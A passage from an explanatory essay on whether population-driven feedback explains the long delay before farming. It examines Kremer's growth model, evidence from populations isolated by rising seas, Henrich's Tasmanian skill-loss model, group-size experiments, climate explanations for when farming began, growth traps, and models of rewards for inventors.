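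Christiano agrees with Garfinkel that the data are poor but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if the figures provide almost no evidence, people should fall back on what seemed likely before they looked at them. He finds noisy, continuous acceleration simpler than a series of separate exponentials, which needs more adjustable numbers. The idea of separate exponentials also owes much of its appeal to the traditional story of two great revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. After 1500, when the data are better, growth clearly kept speeding up.

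Garfinkel answers that his starting point rests on more than population totals. Hunter-gatherers could not build up herds, fields and buildings as farmers could, and farmers could not draw on coal and oil, so he expects growth to work differently in each era. He suspects that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before farming. Christiano grants that growth might jump when the food people produce overtakes the food they find, but he sees no equally clear reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. The two therefore disagree less about the long delay than it first appears, because the delay ended with the shift to farming, the transition Christiano finds easiest to accept.

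Christiano also says that zero growth before farming would undermine his case for continuous acceleration, but he thinks growth was slow rather than zero.

Roodman's main objection, in the same discussion, is that Garfinkel tests the wrong value of *B*. Any positive *B* leads to a singularity, so rejecting a *B* of 1 does little to rule one out, and Garfinkel's range stops just short of Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel concedes the point. The objection defends the singularity well, but it gives little support to the feedback as an explanation of the delay, because a *B* near 0.5 makes the delay far too short. The population figures up to 1700 are unreliable, and the exponential assumptions behind them push the estimate of *B* towards zero. Garfinkel's range therefore does not rule out the simple one-constant account, as it would if the figures were reliable.

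Roodman also objects that Garfinkel never specifies how errors should behave, so nobody can measure whether one model fits better than another. But Roodman is open to the idea that growth came in bursts, and his favourite part of Garfinkel's work is the radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise says that it is ambiguous how well the past data fit acceleration, and suggests that perfect information might show a mixture of smooth acceleration and distinct stages.

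### What is known about growth during the delay

Average growth over the delay was tiny whichever estimates are right. If the population rose from only 100,000 in 300,000 BC to 10 million in 10,000 BC, it grew a hundredfold, far more than any of the published figures imply, but still by only 0.0016% a year. It would then have grown by about 0.034% a year until 1600, more than twenty times as fast. No plausible error in the figures changes the conclusion that growth sped up enormously near the end of the delay or after it.

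It is less clear how growth behaved during the delay. It may have risen slowly, as the feedback predicts, or booms and crashes may have cancelled out for most of the time, or little may have happened until a surge around 50,000 years ago. Radiocarbon dating covers at most the last 13% of the period and shows that part imprecisely.

Deevey's guesses and those of McEvedy and Jones lead to opposite conclusions about the theory. With Deevey's 1 million people in 300,000 BC, Kremer's constant predicts a delay of roughly the right length. McEvedy and Jones have 1.7 million people living at an unchanged density until about 100,000 BC. On their account, the population didn't grow for some 200,000 years, more than two thirds of the delay. At the rate Kremer's constant implies, a population of that size would have reached the singularity in about 112,000 years. Christiano says zero growth of this kind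 would undermine continuous acceleration. Both accounts come from multiplying an assumed density by an assumed area, and nobody has yet found evidence that could decide between them.

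## Separated lands, islands and laboratory groups: does population size drive invention?

Comparing populations that started out alike and then had no contact makes it easier to test whether larger populations cause faster growth. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the ice age, rising seas created some of these populations by covering the land bridges that had linked the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. These populations had almost no contact for the next 11,500 years.

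Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If each land began with the same technology and population density, the larger lands had more people, so they should have had more inventors and eventually better technology and denser populations. Land area should make no difference if population does not affect the pace of technological progress.

### Five lands in 1500

By 1500, the separated lands ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers, and those of Tasmania had even fewer tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four inhabited lands can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of this order arising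 by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

Kremer also predicted how densely people would live in each place. He applied the strict hyperbola to each land separately:

density in 1500 = 1 / (1/*d* − *k* × *t* × *T*)

Here *d* is the density in 10,000 BC, *t* is the 11,500 years of separation, *T* is the land area and *k* is the growth constant. He set *d* at 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere and assumed that all land was equally good. He then chose *k* to make the model fit the Old World. This required a value of 3.35% per billion people, about six times his regression value.

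| Land | Area (million km²) | People in 1500 | Observed density (per km²) | Predicted density (per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set *k*) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that population density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, although Australia has more than 100 times as much land as Tasmania. It also explains why the gap between the Old World and Australia is so much wider. When growth is hyperbolic, extra land makes little difference at first but an enormous difference later.

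The predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the observed density. Kremer could raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate land, but that is still little more than half the observed density. His population figure for the Americas is also at the low end of published estimates, so most other estimates would make the error larger. To reach 14 million people from the same starting density, the Americas would have needed a constant of about 6.7%, twice the Old World's.

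The Old World figure is hard to use as evidence, too. With a constant of 3.35%, the Old World's population would have become infinite about 73 years after 1500. The prediction for 1500 is very sensitive to the constant because it is so close to this singularity. A constant just 2% lower would give a density of about 1.2 instead of 4.85. The same change would barely alter the prediction for the Americas, so a small adjustment to the constant cannot remove that error.

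### Crops, animals and latitude

With odds of 1 in 24, the ranking is unlikely to be luck, but it could be due to something other than population that also varies with land area. A larger continent has more kinds of wild plants and animals, so it is more likely to have some that people can farm. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, a blog post that draws on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, points out that mainland Australia had no major crops or animals that could be domesticated until Europeans brought them. Australians might therefore have remained hunter-gatherers even if they had started with a much larger population.

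Diamond's book also stresses latitude. Eurasia is widest from east to west, so crops could spread far within similar climates and day lengths. The Americas are longest from north to south, so crops could not spread as easily. If crops, animals and latitude decided which peoples took up farming, the Old World could have ended up ahead in technology even if population had no effect on invention.

Five cases are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Much of the ranking depends on whether people farmed, which they did only in the two largest lands. Flinders Island adds little evidence, since a few families on a small island can die out through bad luck whatever their technology.

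Kremer adds the example of Britain, which fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming there in about 4000 BC and metalworking in about 2300 BC. Britain's history fits his theory, but it illustrates the value of contact at least as well.

### How a small group could lose a skill

Tasmanians may also have lost skills, which cannot happen in Kremer's basic model. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offered an explanation based on the number of people who can learn from one another.

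His model follows a single skill, such as making fishing nets. Each generation of learners tries to copy the best net-maker in the group. Copying is difficult, so most end up worse than the person they copied. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Somebody in a large group will probably surpass the old master, but in a small group even the best learner may fall short, and the skill then declines from one generation to the next.

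Write *L* for the amount by which a typical copy falls short, *V* for how much copies vary, and *N* for the number of people in the group. The result is:

change in average skill per generation = *V* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *L*

The term ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich chose for the results of copying. The skill improves only if *N* is above a threshold:

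*N* > e^(*L*/*V* − 0.577)

For a skill with an *L* eight times *V*, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. If *L* is only five times *V*, the threshold is 83. A group that shrank from 4,000 learners to 800 would therefore gradually lose the harder skill while still improving at the easier one.

Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania, where about 4,000 people lived when Europeans arrived. Leaving out children and older people, and assuming that men and women learned different skills, he estimates that about 800 people were learning any one skill. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians had belonged to a much larger network that reached into southern Australia.

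The Tasmanians whom Europeans met had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres north across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Excavations suggest a decline in Tasmania. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although fish may once have supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. But stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

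Some archaeologists think Tasmanians had good reasons for these changes. Seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish in a cold climate, and grease may have protected the skin better than clothing did. Henrich responds that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder place and hunted similar animals, but had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and tailored skins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. At least twice as many people lived there as in Tasmania, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, by contrast, lived in the tropics on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for last place in a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

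### Was anything lost?

Critics dispute both the evidence from Tasmania and the model's assumptions about how people learn. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) note that bone points are the only objects Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre. If a shortage of learners caused the hardest skills to be lost first, those skills should have disappeared before the making of bone points.

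This is a strong objection to the claim that Tasmanians lost their most complex technology. The evidence about fishing is also uncertain, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. But Henrich says Tasmanians either lost or never developed most of the missing tools, and the critique does not explain why they had so many fewer tools than their neighbours. Tasmania is better evidence that small, isolated populations invent slowly than that they lose technology they already have. Slow invention is also closer to what the growth models assume.

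Vaesen and colleagues also object that hunter-gatherers mostly learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman in the group. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, or where everyone copies the most common behaviour, larger groups are no more skilled than smaller ones. People also don't have to abandon a skill when their best performers die. They can practise more, trade, or accept a net that catches 90 fish a day instead of 100.

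The objection that people learn from their parents works only if they learn from no one else. Henrich had already considered a version in which people copy a parent most of the time and the best performer the rest of the time. Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. Vaesen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that Siberian hunter-gatherers first learned from their parents and later improved their skills in various ways, including by copying successful people. A tendency to copy the majority would weaken the model more, as would a different definition of complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less when complexity depends on how closely the parts of a tool affect one another.

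### Counting tools on islands and continents

Pacific islands allow a test with more cases. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific peoples around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each. The writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which counted as 16. Islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, was at the other extreme.

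Unlike earlier tests on continents, the study took contact between populations into account. All ten peoples also fished in tropical or subtropical seas, so their climates differed less than those of Tasmania and Eurasia. But ten is a small sample, and Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Oceanian nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

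Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders from around the world. Groups with larger populations tended to have more tools and more complex ones, even when the researchers allowed for environmental risk (the danger that food would run out).

Hunter-gatherers do not show the same pattern. *Tool use as adaptation*, an editorial on related work, describes a comparison of North American hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk, not population, best explained how rich their toolkits were. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population, and both dealt with food producers. A larger farming society may have better tools simply because it has full-time specialists, such as carpenters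 and smiths, and neither study controlled for this. In 2024, *Expanding the causal menu* still cited a count in which more than two thirds of the tests did not support population.

These results are awkward for a population-based explanation of the long delay, since everyone alive during it was a hunter-gatherer. But the number of negative studies overstates the evidence against an effect of population size. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, report that several of these studies reused the same data. The studies also treated neighbouring groups as isolated, although a band of 200 people that trades with twenty other bands can learn from thousands. Derex and Mesoudi add that risk determines how much people need elaborate tools, while population limits what they can invent and remember. A large population may therefore have few tools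 if simple ones meet its needs.

Adam Powell and two colleagues proposed in 2009 that the transition to richer toolkits and ornaments, which happened in different regions during the later part of the delay, began when a region's population became dense enough. To test this, they used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the density Europe had at the start of its own transition. The timing matched in some regions but not in others. Vaesen and colleagues report that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population was shrinking during its transition, 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, and Europe's was at a low point during its own. But genetic estimates are a poor guide to the number of people, so neither a match nor a mismatch is strong evidence.

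### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and asked them to draw arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a demonstration and then played 15 rounds. In each round, the computer scored his tool by how much food it would catch, and between rounds he could learn from his teammates' designs. Most students' first tools were worse than the one in the demonstration, but by the end, students in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or surpassed it. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of larger groups seemed to level off.

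Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. But other experiments support an advantage for larger groups. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups did better. Derex and Mesoudi count five supporting experiments by four research teams, including one in which people passed on knot-tying and image-editing techniques.

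The largest experiment, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite. 543 students made paper planes in chains of eight generations, and each student looked at one, two or four planes from the generation before. The table shows how much farther planes flew in the eighth generation than in the first. In the comparison group, each student worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

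| Planes each student saw | Change in flight distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | +1.38 |
| One | +1.21 |
| Two | +0.22 |
| Four | −0.23 |

In the first generation, the best of four planes usually flew farther than the best of two, so larger groups did have better planes to copy. But students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, perhaps because they could not remember so many designs. Fay and colleagues made everyone study every plane, whereas players in the arrowhead experiment could go straight to a high-scoring design. A large group seems to help only if people can find the best example and ignore the rest. Outside the laboratory, people can usually choose whom to watch, so the arrowhead experiment is probably closer to ordinary life.

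None of these experiments can show how strong the effect would be in a whole species. They lasted a few rounds and compared groups of at most 16 people, all working on a task the researchers had chosen. Kremer's model requires invention to keep rising in proportion to population as it grows from a few million to a few billion.

### Population size and connection

In Henrich's model, *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, so it depends on how well connected a population is as well as on its size. It can rise without population growth if separate groups start to meet. Derex and Mesoudi describe a simulation in which more migration between groups had much the same effect as a larger population.

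More contact does not always help. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to develop a virtual remedy for a virus by combining ingredients. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from both. In some groups, all members saw one another's remedies after each of 72 trials. Other groups were split into three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs.

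The fully connected groups improved faster at first, but none of them completed both paths. Their members soon copied the same successful remedy, and the groups reached their best score after an average of only 35 trials. Of the partly connected groups, 58.3% completed both paths, because their pairs had explored different paths before they met. Participants in this game could copy a discovery without effort, so isolated pairs ran little risk of losing what they knew. That risk is greater in real life, so Derex and Boyd expect a moderate amount of contact to work best.

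The growth models require only that more people produce more new ideas and that those ideas eventually reach others, so they do not need close contact. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* helps separate three possible effects of population: larger groups contain more inventors, larger groups are less likely to forget a tool, and contact lets groups combine what they know. The growth models rely on the first effect. Henrich's model is about whether learners can keep up with what earlier people knew. Studies of toolkits measure how many tools people had at one date, and that number depends on all three effects.

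Population can affect the speed of invention without much affecting the level of skill a group finally reaches, as a mathematical model in *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* shows. In that model, a larger population reaches its final level sooner because innovations arise more often, but the difference is small unless innovation is very rare. Innovation was very rare during the long delay, so population may have mattered then even if it explains little about the toolkits of recent hunter-gatherers. By Kremer's reasoning, neighbouring peoples who had exchanged ideas for thousands of years should have similar technology whatever their own numbers. The negative studies on continents therefore neither refute nor support his theory.

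Even if Henrich's model is right, it does not establish Kremer's. In Henrich's formula the effect of population size is logarithmic, so a group a thousand times larger gains only 6.9 × *V* more per generation. As in Lee's model, this effect is too weak to produce a long delay easily. Henrich's threshold also means that a small population could stop making progress altogether, a trap that the basic feedback lacks.

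The separated lands are the only direct evidence here of growth over thousands of years. They fit the claim that larger populations advance faster, but the poor result for the Americas leaves the strength of the effect uncertain. Changes in contact between groups may have mattered as much as changes in population size. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models groups that meet and combine their inventions, some of which allow the land to feed more people. Derex and Boyd point to signs that contact between distant groups increased late in the delay, when people carried tools and raw materials farther and wore ornaments more regularly. If so, each person's ideas reached more people, and growth could have sped up even at the same population size.

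## Explanations that need a trigger or a threshold

Explanations that compete with the feedback account attribute the delay to a specific cause: a late change in the brain or in language, an ice-age climate that ruled out farming, a trap that held small populations back, or poor rewards for inventors. Some would make the feedback unnecessary, while others would only change one of the constants in the feedback model.

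### A late change in the brain or in language

The anthropologist Richard Klein holds that people acquired fully modern brains only about 40,000 years ago, a view that Dow and Reed call controversial. The main evidence is a change in tools. From about 45,000 years ago, people in southwest Asia and then elsewhere struck long, sharp blades from flint and made them into knives, scrapers and awls that could carve antler, bone and ivory. They also stored food, traded raw materials over long distances and made much more art.

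Roodman takes his similar date for language from the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who counts natural language as the last of seven major transitions in the history of life. Roodman argues that once people could talk, they could share ideas more quickly and flexibly than any earlier animal. Kremer also allowed for biological evolution, so both concede that their longest series may combine two different processes.

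The feedback account can include a change of this kind. In Kremer's model, it would raise *g*, each person's research productivity, and growth would speed up from then on. It could not explain the whole delay, because people who could talk and carve ivory still hunted and gathered for about another 30,000 years.

The late date is also doubtful. North African shell beads are at least 100,000 years older, and Dow and Reed mention bone tools and jewellery in South Africa from 77,000 years ago. The archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef regards the South African finds as isolated cases with no lasting influence. He may be right, but small, scattered groups would explain an invention's failure to last at least as well as limited brains would. The hand stencil on Muna is a harder problem for Klein's date, because a genetic change 40,000 years ago would have had to spread to populations already living as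 far apart as Africa and Indonesia.

Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, describe a slower process, in which the capacity to build on earlier people's knowledge evolved over several hundred thousand years. This is easier to reconcile with the African finds. It would also help explain why growth per person-year was so much lower during the delay than just after it.

If better brains had started the change, new tools should have appeared before the population grew. Dow and Reed report that the archaeologist Mary Stiner and colleagues found the opposite order in southwest Asia. Judging by the sizes of the animals people hunted, the population grew first, during a relatively warm phase of the ice age. This order fits the feedback account, in which more people have more ideas, but it also fits an explanation based on climate.

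### An ice-age climate too unstable for farming

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that agriculture was impossible in the Pleistocene, which includes the ice ages, but mandatory in the Holocene, the warm, stable period that began about 11,600 years ago.

Richerson and colleagues base their main argument on climate variability. Sediments off California show swings in water temperature of about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Many of the changes were abrupt, and some warm or cold spikes lasted only a decade or two. Even now, bad weather destroys around 10% of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts as severe as those that now come once a century might have come once a decade, so farmers would have suffered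 crippling losses in more years than not.

Foragers could cope with this by switching to whatever grew well that year, but farmers who depended on one or two plants could not. Stored grain gets people through a winter but not several bad years in a row. A group also needs many generations to develop a balanced diet based on plants and reorganise its work around them, and the climate kept changing faster than that.

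The air also contained less carbon dioxide during the last ice age, about 190 parts per million compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants grew less as a result, and they lost more water while taking in the gas, at a time when much of the world was already dry. Richerson and colleagues cannot tell which of these difficulties mattered most.

The best evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean. During a warm spell between about 14,500 and 12,900 years ago, the Natufians, a hunter-gatherer people, settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. The cold then returned for more than a thousand years, in an episode called the Younger Dryas, and they went back to a mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so their retreat suggests that the unstable climate was a serious obstacle in its own right. When the cold ended, their successors domesticated the same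 plants. People had the basic tools for processing plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, so a lack of equipment had not held them back.

Richerson and colleagues argue that once farming was possible, it was bound to spread. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so over time they outnumber and displace their neighbours. The researchers' mathematical analysis also counts against the archaeologist Mark Cohen's older theory that slow population growth eventually forced people to farm. Populations grow so quickly when food allows that they are nearly always close to the most their food supply can support, so the pace of innovation must set the pace of change. This objection does not apply to Kremer's model, which also assumes that populations stay near this maximum.

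The climate explanation and the feedback can therefore both hold, with climate determining when farming could start and the feedback explaining why growth accelerated afterwards. Evidence from the following millennia supports this. Mishra and Tol (2026), in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*, estimate that the area with a climate farmers could use grew from 5 million square kilometres in 9000 BC to 125 million by the time of Christ. They attribute less than 1% of this growth to changes in climate and essentially all of it to better methods. "Better methods" is whatever remains after they subtract the effects of climate, sea level and ice, so it does not measure invention directly, but the contrast is very large.

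### The warm period in which nobody farmed

Climate alone does not easily explain why farming began in the Holocene and not in an earlier warm period, from about 126,000 to 116,000 years ago. Some records suggest that the earlier climate was stable for about as long as the Holocene's has been, and carbon dioxide was high and steady. Yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming or farming tools from that period.

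Richerson and colleagues reply that people then were probably not capable of developing agriculture, either mentally or culturally. They add that the warm period may have been less stable than the Holocene, but admit that the evidence is mixed. The first reply makes the climate explanation depend on a late change in human abilities, which later finds in Africa have made harder to defend.

The feedback account's explanation is that there were too few people with too little knowledge to build on. But Kremer's figures make this harder to accept. If population grew at a steady rate between his dates, about 2.2 million people were alive in 120,000 BC, compared with 4 million in 10,000 BC. With a land share of one third, his model would put technology in 120,000 BC only about 18% below its level in 10,000 BC. Either farming needed a level of knowledge that people had barely reached by 10,000 BC,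 or the population figures are badly wrong, or something besides population had changed.

### Farming on separate continents

The strongest evidence for a climatic trigger is that people in several parts of the world, including the Americas, independently took up farming within a few thousand years of the warming. Mishra and Tol's data contain seven independent inventions of farming, or eight with New Guinea, all after 10,000 BC. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Andrea Matranga draws the usual conclusion that a worldwide change in climate must have been a key cause.

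A rough calculation shows how surprising the timing would otherwise be. Suppose hunter-gatherers had the same small chance of inventing farming in every person-year they lived. By Kremer's figures, they lived about 157 billion person-years between 60,000 years ago and 10,000 BC. Even if 5 million of them had remained until AD 1500, they would have lived only another 58 billion. The chance that all seven inventions would come after 10,000 BC is about 1 in 10,000.

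A defender of the feedback can reply that the chance varied with what people already knew, and that these peoples had learned much of it together. According to Dow and Reed, people reached the Americas by about 15,000 years ago. They brought tailored clothing, new kinds of shelter and a toolkit of very small blades that hunters in northern China had developed some 15,000 years earlier. Their ancestors had thus shared in the Old World's knowledge for about 95% of the species' history. If farming depends on many earlier skills, such as grinding seeds and storing food, then Americans and Eurasians had learned about the same ones by the time they separated, and it would be no great coincidence if they learned the rest at similar times.

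This reply works fairly well for the Americas but less well for New Guinea, where people domesticated bananas and taro. New Guinea was joined to Australia when the sea was low, and people had settled Australia by at least 36,000 years ago. Unless ideas kept crossing the water, New Guineans had been isolated for more than twice as long as Americans, yet they too began farming in the Holocene. The reply also doesn't explain why so many peoples became ready to farm just as the climate improved.

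Climate does not fully explain the timing either. A better climate seems to have been necessary for farming, but it was not enough. Hunter-gatherers kept their way of life in much of western North America and Australia until Europeans arrived, although parts of both were well suited to farming. The first farms in some other centres also appeared thousands of years after those in southwest Asia.

Mishra and Tol tested Matranga's proposal that stronger contrasts between summer and winter led people to store food and settle down, which prepared them for farming. They divided the world into 1,090 large cells and the last 21,000 years into steps of 500 years, then looked at where and when people invented farming. Each extra degree of difference between the warmest and coldest months raised the odds of inventing farming by about 16%. That result is not statistically significant under a method better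 suited to so few inventions.

They also found that denser populations were more likely to invent farming, as the feedback account predicts, with a doubling of density associated with about four times the odds. But this result is based on seven events and is significant only at the 10% level. The density figures come from HYDE, which partly projects recent populations backwards. The borders of American states are even visible in its map for 10,000 BC. HYDE may therefore overstate the early density of places where farming later supported many people.

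Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, treat the start of farming as one large jump in technology that set off a long series of smaller ones. Places that began farming earlier, often because they had more wild species that people could domesticate, had denser populations between AD 1 and 1500. This supports the idea that farming changed the course of growth, but the feedback would produce the same pattern after a head start from any cause.

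### Foraging as an equilibrium

Dow and Reed go further than Richerson and colleagues. In their model, hunter-gatherers in a steady climate eventually stop making progress altogether.

The land offers many kinds of wild food, but people use only some of them. The model represents the method for getting each food as a string of *Q* digits, each of which is right or wrong. Children copy their elders' methods with occasional mistakes, and keep a changed method only if it works better. From one generation to the next, the chance of getting one more digit right is:

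chance of progress = 1 − e^(−λ × *n* × ρ × (*Q* − *q*))

Here λ measures how often children make copying mistakes, *n* is the labour people spend on that food, ρ is the size of the next generation divided by the size of this one, and *q* is the number of digits already right. A larger population spends more labour on each food, so its methods improve faster, much as in Kremer's model. But as *q* approaches *Q*, the chance of improvement falls to zero, because the method cannot get any better. Methods for unused foods don't improve either, since nobody practises them. People end up very good at what they do, with no reason to try anything else, and long-run growth is zero.

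A better climate can free people from dependence on their usual foods. The population grows, crowding makes those foods harder to get, and people try others. If the good climate lasts long enough, they become skilled at using the new foods and may keep the gain even after conditions worsen. For example, people in Italy added hares and rabbits to their diet 19,000 to 17,000 years ago and people in southwest Asia did so 13,000 to 11,000 years ago, as the climate improved, although the animals had been there all along. In the eastern Mediterranean, people seem to have started eating more small, quick animals before they had nets and traps good enough to catch them efficiently.

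This model explains why the ice age was a bad time for progress. In temperate regions the climate changed too often for people to perfect new methods, while in the tropics it may have changed too little to make them try any. The model's weak point is the ceiling, which Dow and Reed assume. A forager who has perfected the spear can still invent the bow, and it is not obvious why such inventions should run out before population growth makes new foods attractive. The ratchet also makes the theory more like its rival than it first appears. If people keep a gain from each long warm spell, many warm spells produce a series of steps that looks like slow growth over 300,000 years.

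The two climate theories differ on what started farming. Dow and Reed think cultivation began in southwest Asia during the Younger Dryas, when drought drove people into a few well-watered places and wild food there ran short. Richerson and colleagues regard the same episode as a setback. They point out that about 15 similar cold spells during the last ice age had not led to farming anywhere. Dow and Reed reply that this one followed 1,500 to 2,000 mild years in which the population had grown. To settle this, archaeologists would need to date the first cultivation to within a few centuries, but radiocarbon dates around 11,600 years ago are unusually imprecise because samples of different ages give nearly the same reading.

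Dow and Reed also think that if the ice had returned about 5,000 years ago, people might well have gone back to hunting and gathering, and to a world with little or no progress. This conflicts with the feedback account.

### Traps

A population can also fail to grow because it loses productive capacity as fast as it adds more. In Roodman's million-year fit, this steady loss, or depreciation, outweighs the feedback whenever output is below the break-even level.

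Roodman illustrates this with a simulated economy that has four inputs: technology, physical capital, population, and human capital (people's skills). Output is reinvested in all four, while depreciation removes 0.1% of technology, 3% of physical capital and 2% of the other two every year. Population started at 1 in both of Roodman's runs, but the other inputs started at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other, about 0.3% lower. With the higher value, the economy stayed nearly still for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800. With the lower value, depreciation outpaced reinvestment and the economy never took off. Roodman chose the higher value to produce a date near the Industrial Revolution, so the date is not evidence for the model.

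The long quiet stretch occurs because growth and depreciation almost cancel each other near the break-even level. In Roodman's simpler equation with one variable and no shocks, the length of the wait is:

years to explosion = ln(1/gap) / (depreciation rate × *B*)

where gap = 1 − (break-even output / starting output)^*B*. The wait becomes very long only if the gap is tiny. With the constants from Roodman's million-year fit, each tenfold reduction in the gap adds about 112,000 years. To wait 302,000 years, humanity would have had to start with output just 0.4% above the break-even level. A slow escape from this kind of threshold can therefore imitate the long delay, but only through an extraordinary coincidence.

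People also could not have stayed below the threshold for the whole delay, because depreciation at the rate in that fit would reduce a million people to about ten between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. A trap that lasts as long as the delay has to be stable, so that the population recovers after a fall and shrinks back after a rise. Dow and Reed's equilibrium has this property because the Malthusian limit restores the population after a bad period. Loss of skills in small groups might create a similar trap if the remaining skills could still support the group.

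Population estimates for three dates cannot distinguish a stable trap from slow growth. Suppose the population stayed at 1 million from 300,000 to 20,000 BC and then quadrupled in the next 10,000 years. Its average growth over the whole period would be 0.0005% a year, the same as if it had grown steadily. Even a perfect record of the world total might look smooth if separate groups escaped the trap at different times.

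Under slow feedback, every generation adds some knowledge and brings the end of the delay closer, so after 250,000 years most of the wait is over. In a stable trap with a constant chance of escape, however, people who have waited 250,000 years are no closer to the end than people who have waited one. The length of the delay then depends on luck, or on when the climate changed, so it is weak evidence of how much human thinking it took to reach farming.

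### Rewards for inventors

Economists who study institutions often argue that people invent more when they can profit from it. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, added this incentive to a model much like Kremer's. A share of output goes to inventors, and in equilibrium the same share of workers spend their time on new ideas. The inventors' share may depend on patents, prizes, royal patrons or secure property.

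Jones calculated how many new ideas per year the model needs to match world population since 25,000 BC. He then divided the increase among three causes: a larger population, higher rewards, and spillovers, in which past ideas help new research. The table shows each factor relative to its value in the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BC. The last column is the product of the three, apart from differences due to rounding and averaging.

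| Period | Population | Spillovers | Rewards | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 26.9 | 39 |
| 1500–1900 | 38 | 2.6 | 39 | 3,834 |
| 20th century | 108 | 4 | 245 | 110,467 |

On these figures, rewards contributed more than twice as much as population to the 110,000-fold increase. Before 1900 the two were about equally important.

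However, Jones had no data on rewards in prehistory. He set the share at 5% for the twentieth century and worked out the earlier values so that the model would reproduce the population figures exactly. Anything else that affected growth, such as a better climate, more contact between groups or a change in the brain, therefore counts as a change in rewards. In the model, only 0.003% of people were looking for new ideas in 25,000 BC, or about 100 people worldwide. By 5000 BC that share was about 120 times as high, although neither writing nor patents existed yet. The model also has no new ideas between 500 BC and AD 600, a period that includes much of classical Greece and the whole of the Roman Empire.

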